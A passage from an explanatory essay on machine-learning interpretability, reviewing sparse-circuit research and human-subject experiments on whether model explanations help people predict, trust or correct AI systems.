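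They then chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could do each one. To test a circuit, they froze everything outside it at average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 elements and 9 connections. One hidden unit detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The model's attention mechanism uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. Freezing the rest of the model left performance on the task nearly perfect, while removing the circuit's elements badly damaged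 performance.

Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. It averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text instead of counting the open brackets. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2. Among 40 symbols they give 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10 would give. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used their description to predict a failure that nobody had built into the test.

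Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took about a day's work. Circuits for harder tasks were messier, and they say that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

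A small circuit may also misdescribe the model. An informal study, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the small circuits and then tried the same search on a nonsense task, writing "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model had learned to do this. The search still found a circuit of about 30 elements that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 elements for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". By choosing which elements to remove, the search had produced behavior the model didn't normally show.

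The study found the same fault on a real task. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", the model should continue with "him", to match the first name. Every sentence used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% in those cases. These results count against the method of finding circuits, not against sparse training. The study also set the removed elements to zero instead of to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and possibly less faithful.

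Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not choose tasks in advance. They removed one weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule by restoring the weight in only some places. For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule did *not* apply had to undo at most a quarter. The rule also had to work on text the language model had not seen.

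By this test, 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a short description, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In an ordinary model trained on the same stories, 1.5% did, and in another ordinary model, 0.4%. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. A rule for *when* a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

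Other researchers have looked for small circuits in networks that people already use, so they don't have to train a sparse network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a table of weights W with the product of two tables, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections, which researchers can switch off separately. They compared methods only when the altered models predicted text about equally well, and their method typically needed fewer connections to reproduce a task. They tested it on one table in a model with 27 billion weights and on all 48 main tables in the much older and smaller GPT-2 Small. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the ordinary hidden units of language models give circuits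 as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which fits Cammarata's view that the units are more readable than most researchers supposed.

### What would settle it

Lillicrap and Kording proposed a demanding test. A good description of a network would let people write an equally capable program without training it. The description of the quotation-mark circuit passes, since a programmer could set the circuit's nine connections by hand. No description of a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object comes close to passing.

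In a less demanding test, people who have never seen a network would read a description of how it does some task. They would then use the description to predict the network's outputs, including its mistakes, on inputs unlike those the researchers studied. Sentences with two male names would have exposed the faulty circuits, and a bridge without grass would have exposed a bad account of ALVINN. Researchers should also disturb the parts of the network that the description leaves out. A reply to the study of unfaithful circuits recommends removing random selections of these parts, or selections chosen to cause trouble, because the effects of removing them all at once can cancel out.

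The results would be most useful if they covered a series of increasingly capable models. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. If the length of description needed for, say, 99% fidelity on a task grew slowly as the models became more capable, that would be strong evidence that large networks have short, accurate descriptions. If it grew as fast as the amount the models had learned, Lillicrap and Kording would probably be right.

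Proving that a network has no short, accurate description would be harder than proving that it has one. A single example is enough to show that such a description exists, while years of failed searches would not rule it out. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning no program can work out the length of the shortest description for every function. Researchers who never find a short description of a large network may not be able to tell whether none exists or they have missed it.

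## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even a short, accurate description of a network helps its users only if they understand it and do something better as a result. Researchers have to test people to find out whether that happens, and early work on rule extraction seldom included such tests.

Craven and Shavlik admitted that comprehensibility was hard to measure. They measured it by counting the tests in each tree and the symbols in those tests. The two counts gave conflicting results on the task of recognising promoters in DNA, and no biologist was asked which trees were easier to follow. TREPAN's trees had fewer tests than C4.5's (9.2 on average against 11.2) but more than twice as many symbols (23.8 against 11.2).

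Layout can also affect how easy a model is to understand, which a count of symbols doesn't measure. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had inexperienced users answer questions using rules, trees or decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of conditions with the answer for each. They measured how accurate, quick and confident the users were. Tables did best on all three measures, even though they can contain more symbols than the equivalent rules because they repeat conditions.

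Researchers continued to rely on numerical measures of explanations. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) compared five ways of extracting rules, including TREPAN, from networks trained on 15 data sets. It used eight measures, none of which involved a reader, and found no method consistently better than the others. Vilone and Longo acknowledged that nobody knows which properties a set of rules needs for users to understand it.

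Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people, but estimates of the share that do vary widely. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified only 128, or 0.7%, that had tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts for signs of such tests. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five. Many of the tests in the 128 papers were weak. Some researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, and 13 papers didn't report how many people took part.

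### Trust, prediction and decisions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He argued that anyone making this claim should choose a definition, and that anyone offering post-hoc explanations should state their purpose and show that they achieve it. He held simple models to the same standard, since a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small network, and even a single readable weight can mislead. In a weighted sum that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include which patients are elderly or have weak immune systems.

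In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out how to test such claims. The best evidence comes from users doing their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. If that is too expensive, researchers can give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output or working out which input to change to get a different one. Researchers may also count rules or weights without involving people, but mainly after experiments have shown that these counts matter to people. Much of the early work on rule extraction had started with such counts rather than with experiments.

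The right test also depends on whether the explanation is meant to make people trust a system more, help them predict what it will do, or help them make better decisions with it. People often confuse these benefits, although one can occur without the others. A loan officer may trust a system because it gives reasons, yet be unable to predict its decision on the next applicant. Another may predict its decisions well but still not notice when one is wrong.

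### Pricing apartments with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured these outcomes separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each one. Some saw a model that used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used eight facts. Some could read the weights, and others saw only the model's price. The apartments and the model's prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

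Suppose the model's price is m, a participant guesses beforehand that it will be g, and the participant's own final estimate is p. If the apartment actually sold for a, then

error in predicting the model = |m − g|

distance from the model's advice = |m − p|

error in the final estimate = |a − p|

Someone who copies the model every time has a distance of zero, whether or not they understand it.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could read the two weights were clearly the best at predicting the model's price. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the prices from the eight-fact version. But they didn't follow its advice any more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model, which was more accurate than they were.

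The researchers also included two unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other with three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prices were far too high. People who could see the weights had the information they needed to spot this. But their estimates for the three-bathroom apartment stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who couldn't see the weights. Their estimates were also less accurate for the two-bathroom apartment, which was real and had a known selling price. People who had no model did better than both groups.

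A second experiment, with prices closer to those elsewhere in the United States, gave much the same results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could read the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that some apartments had unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the extra detail had probably distracted people from the apartments.

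These results are hard to blame on a poor explanation, because the weights described the model completely and exactly, which LIME and SHAP can't do for a deep network. But the participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars and had nothing at stake. A professional valuer might have noticed the third bathroom. The experiments show that a readable model doesn't automatically help people catch mistakes, and that small changes in presentation can matter as much as readability.

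### More trust in good and bad advice

The evidence that explanations increase trust is better, though not overwhelming. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, reports a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But increasing trust is only worthwhile if the system is trustworthy. Lipton pointed out that if trust just means confidence that a model performs well, good test results should be enough to establish it, and explanations would serve no purpose.

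Researchers can check whether people's trust in a system is deserved by asking them for an answer before and after they see its advice. People should switch to the system's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. An explanation that only makes the system more persuasive will increase switching in both cases.

For example, suppose a loan officer initially disagrees with a system in 40 cases, and the system is right in 20 of them. Without an explanation, she switches to the system's answer in 10 of the cases where it is right and 5 of the cases where it is wrong. With an explanation, she switches in 14 and 9. She gains four right answers and loses four, so she relies on the system more but her decisions are no more accurate overall.

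*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an experiment with much the same pattern. People who found the explanations useful, or who trusted the system, were more willing to accept its good advice but worse at resisting its bad advice. The two effects cancelled out, so neither trust nor perceived usefulness was correlated with better results overall. People who scored well on a test of how the system used its inputs did make better decisions. This is a correlation, and abler people may do better at both, but it suggests that researchers should test what people have understood instead of asking whether they feel they understand.

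Making people more sceptical is not a simple remedy, because a good system is right most of the time. Suppose it answers yes or no and is right in 90% of cases. A user who accepts 95% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones will be right in

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5% of cases

If an explanation helps her correct 50% of the wrong answers but makes her reject a few more of the right ones, so that she accepts only 92%, the result is

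0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 50% = 87.8%

She has become much better at catching errors, but slightly worse at her job overall. The change may still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are the dangerous ones, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Data scientists may be a better audience for explanations than the public. They know how models work and use tools such as SHAP to look for faults before anyone else relies on a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used a readable model with a separate curve for each input, similar to the later pneumonia model that revealed the asthma pattern.

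The researchers had set up six problems of the kinds that data scientists said they met at work. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as careless software might when filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. Four of the 11 participants questioned it. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three different names. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

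A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience tested this trust more severely. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the other participants did and were just as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

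People who used the readable model interpreted its charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP. They were also more suspicious when shown false charts. This supports Rudin's advice to choose readable models, although it doesn't show that readers will notice a model's flaws.

People can lean towards approval even when a description is precise. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether rules written in formal logic would keep a simulated capture-the-flag player safe and let it finish its task. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, and did better on sound rules than on faulty ones because they tended to approve whatever they saw.

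All 197 people in the survey used a tool, so the survey couldn't show whether the tools had made them better or worse at the job. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, through an experiment with 119 practitioners. One group analysed a data set and a model without special explanations. People who received charts from an interpretability tool spent about a fifth as much time on the task as that group, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

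The researchers think people settle for the first explanation that seems good enough. In their example from *Titanic* passenger data, a model predicts that a 37-year-old in first class survived, and the user has to say what change would reverse the prediction. A much lower fare would reverse it. Raising the age to 70 would not for someone in first class, though it sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. A chart showing the general effect of age makes this mistake easier to make.

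Interactive tools, which let users alter the inputs and see the result, didn't solve the problem. People found that they took more effort and still gave inaccurate answers. Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. In the 2020 survey, more experienced people were fooled less often by the false charts, but experience made no such difference in 2024. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and found that novices explored these tools out of curiosity, while experts used them efficiently and cautiously. The study doesn't establish that experts find more faults.

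### Can an explanation expose a false cue?

The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and his co-authors tested this using their classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether the students would trust it. Then they showed the students the same predictions with LIME's explanations.

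| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

The explanations greatly lowered trust in an untrustworthy classifier, but the conditions were favourable. All the students had studied machine learning, the classifier had only one glaring fault, and anyone can recognise snow in a picture. The bird classifier that relied on traces of JPEG compression would have been a much harder test.

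Ribeiro and his co-authors also asked people without training in machine learning to read explanations of a program that sorted posts about religion, and to mark words it should ignore. After the researchers deleted those words and retrained the program, it did better on unfamiliar websites. The readers could choose the words without understanding the whole program, because they only had to recognise that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

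Doctors did much less well in a larger experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with advice from a reasonably accurate AI model, and others with advice from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest x-rays showing which areas had influenced the model. The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time.

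| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps may have helped a little in both situations, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Any protection they offered against the biased model was slight compared with the harm the model did. A clinician diagnosing a patient must notice that the highlighted area is odd, conclude that the model is at fault, and then disregard its advice. The students who looked at the wolves needed only the first two steps, and the researchers had asked them directly whether they trusted the classifier.

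This difference in roles may explain why the successes come mostly from people who build and check models. Pomerleau found the grass, the Pittsburgh researchers found the asthma rule, and Google DeepMind's team found the question marks. All of them were looking for faults, had time to investigate and could change the model or the data afterwards. These cases are evidence that explanations can help such people, but they are not experiments, and nobody knows how many faults other teams missed while looking at similar explanations. Kaur and colleagues' results suggest the number could be large.

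For people who use a finished system, the strongest evidence is that explanations increase their trust, which is the least valuable outcome. Short, readable models also help them predict a system's output, at least on ordinary cases. There is much less evidence that explanations help them make better decisions, and some evidence that explanations can make their decisions worse.

### A trial that could change minds

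The Swedish mammography trial compared screening with and without AI. A trial of explanations would have to compare the same AI advice with and without an explanation. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work without AI, with AI advice alone, with advice and a real explanation, or with advice and a sham explanation taken from a different patient. If the sham explanation worked as well as the real one, the benefit would have come from reassurance rather than from information about the model.

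The cases should include some in which the model relies on a false cue, and the researchers should report separately how often doctors accept right advice and how often they correct wrong advice. If doctors catch 30% of such faults without an explanation, and each doctor in the trial faces one, about 90 doctors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 50%. Serious faults are rare in ordinary work, so if the researchers add many more, doctors may become suspicious and catch faults they would miss in a busy clinic. After a small trial with planted faults, the researchers would therefore need to run a longer one in ordinary practice.

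People who think testing is enough should change their minds if real explanations helped doctors correct dangerous errors without making them reject much good advice. Defenders of explanations would have to concede part of their case if doctors did no better with real explanations than with none, even with training and enough time to read them.

Explanations for people refused a loan need a different kind of trial, because these people want to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what they can do about it, not whether to follow the system's advice. Researchers could give applicants records that contain known errors and measure whether an explanation helps them find the errors and get the decision reversed. Lipton observed in 2016 that little published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions, and none of the experiments discussed here measured whether explanations help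 people do so.
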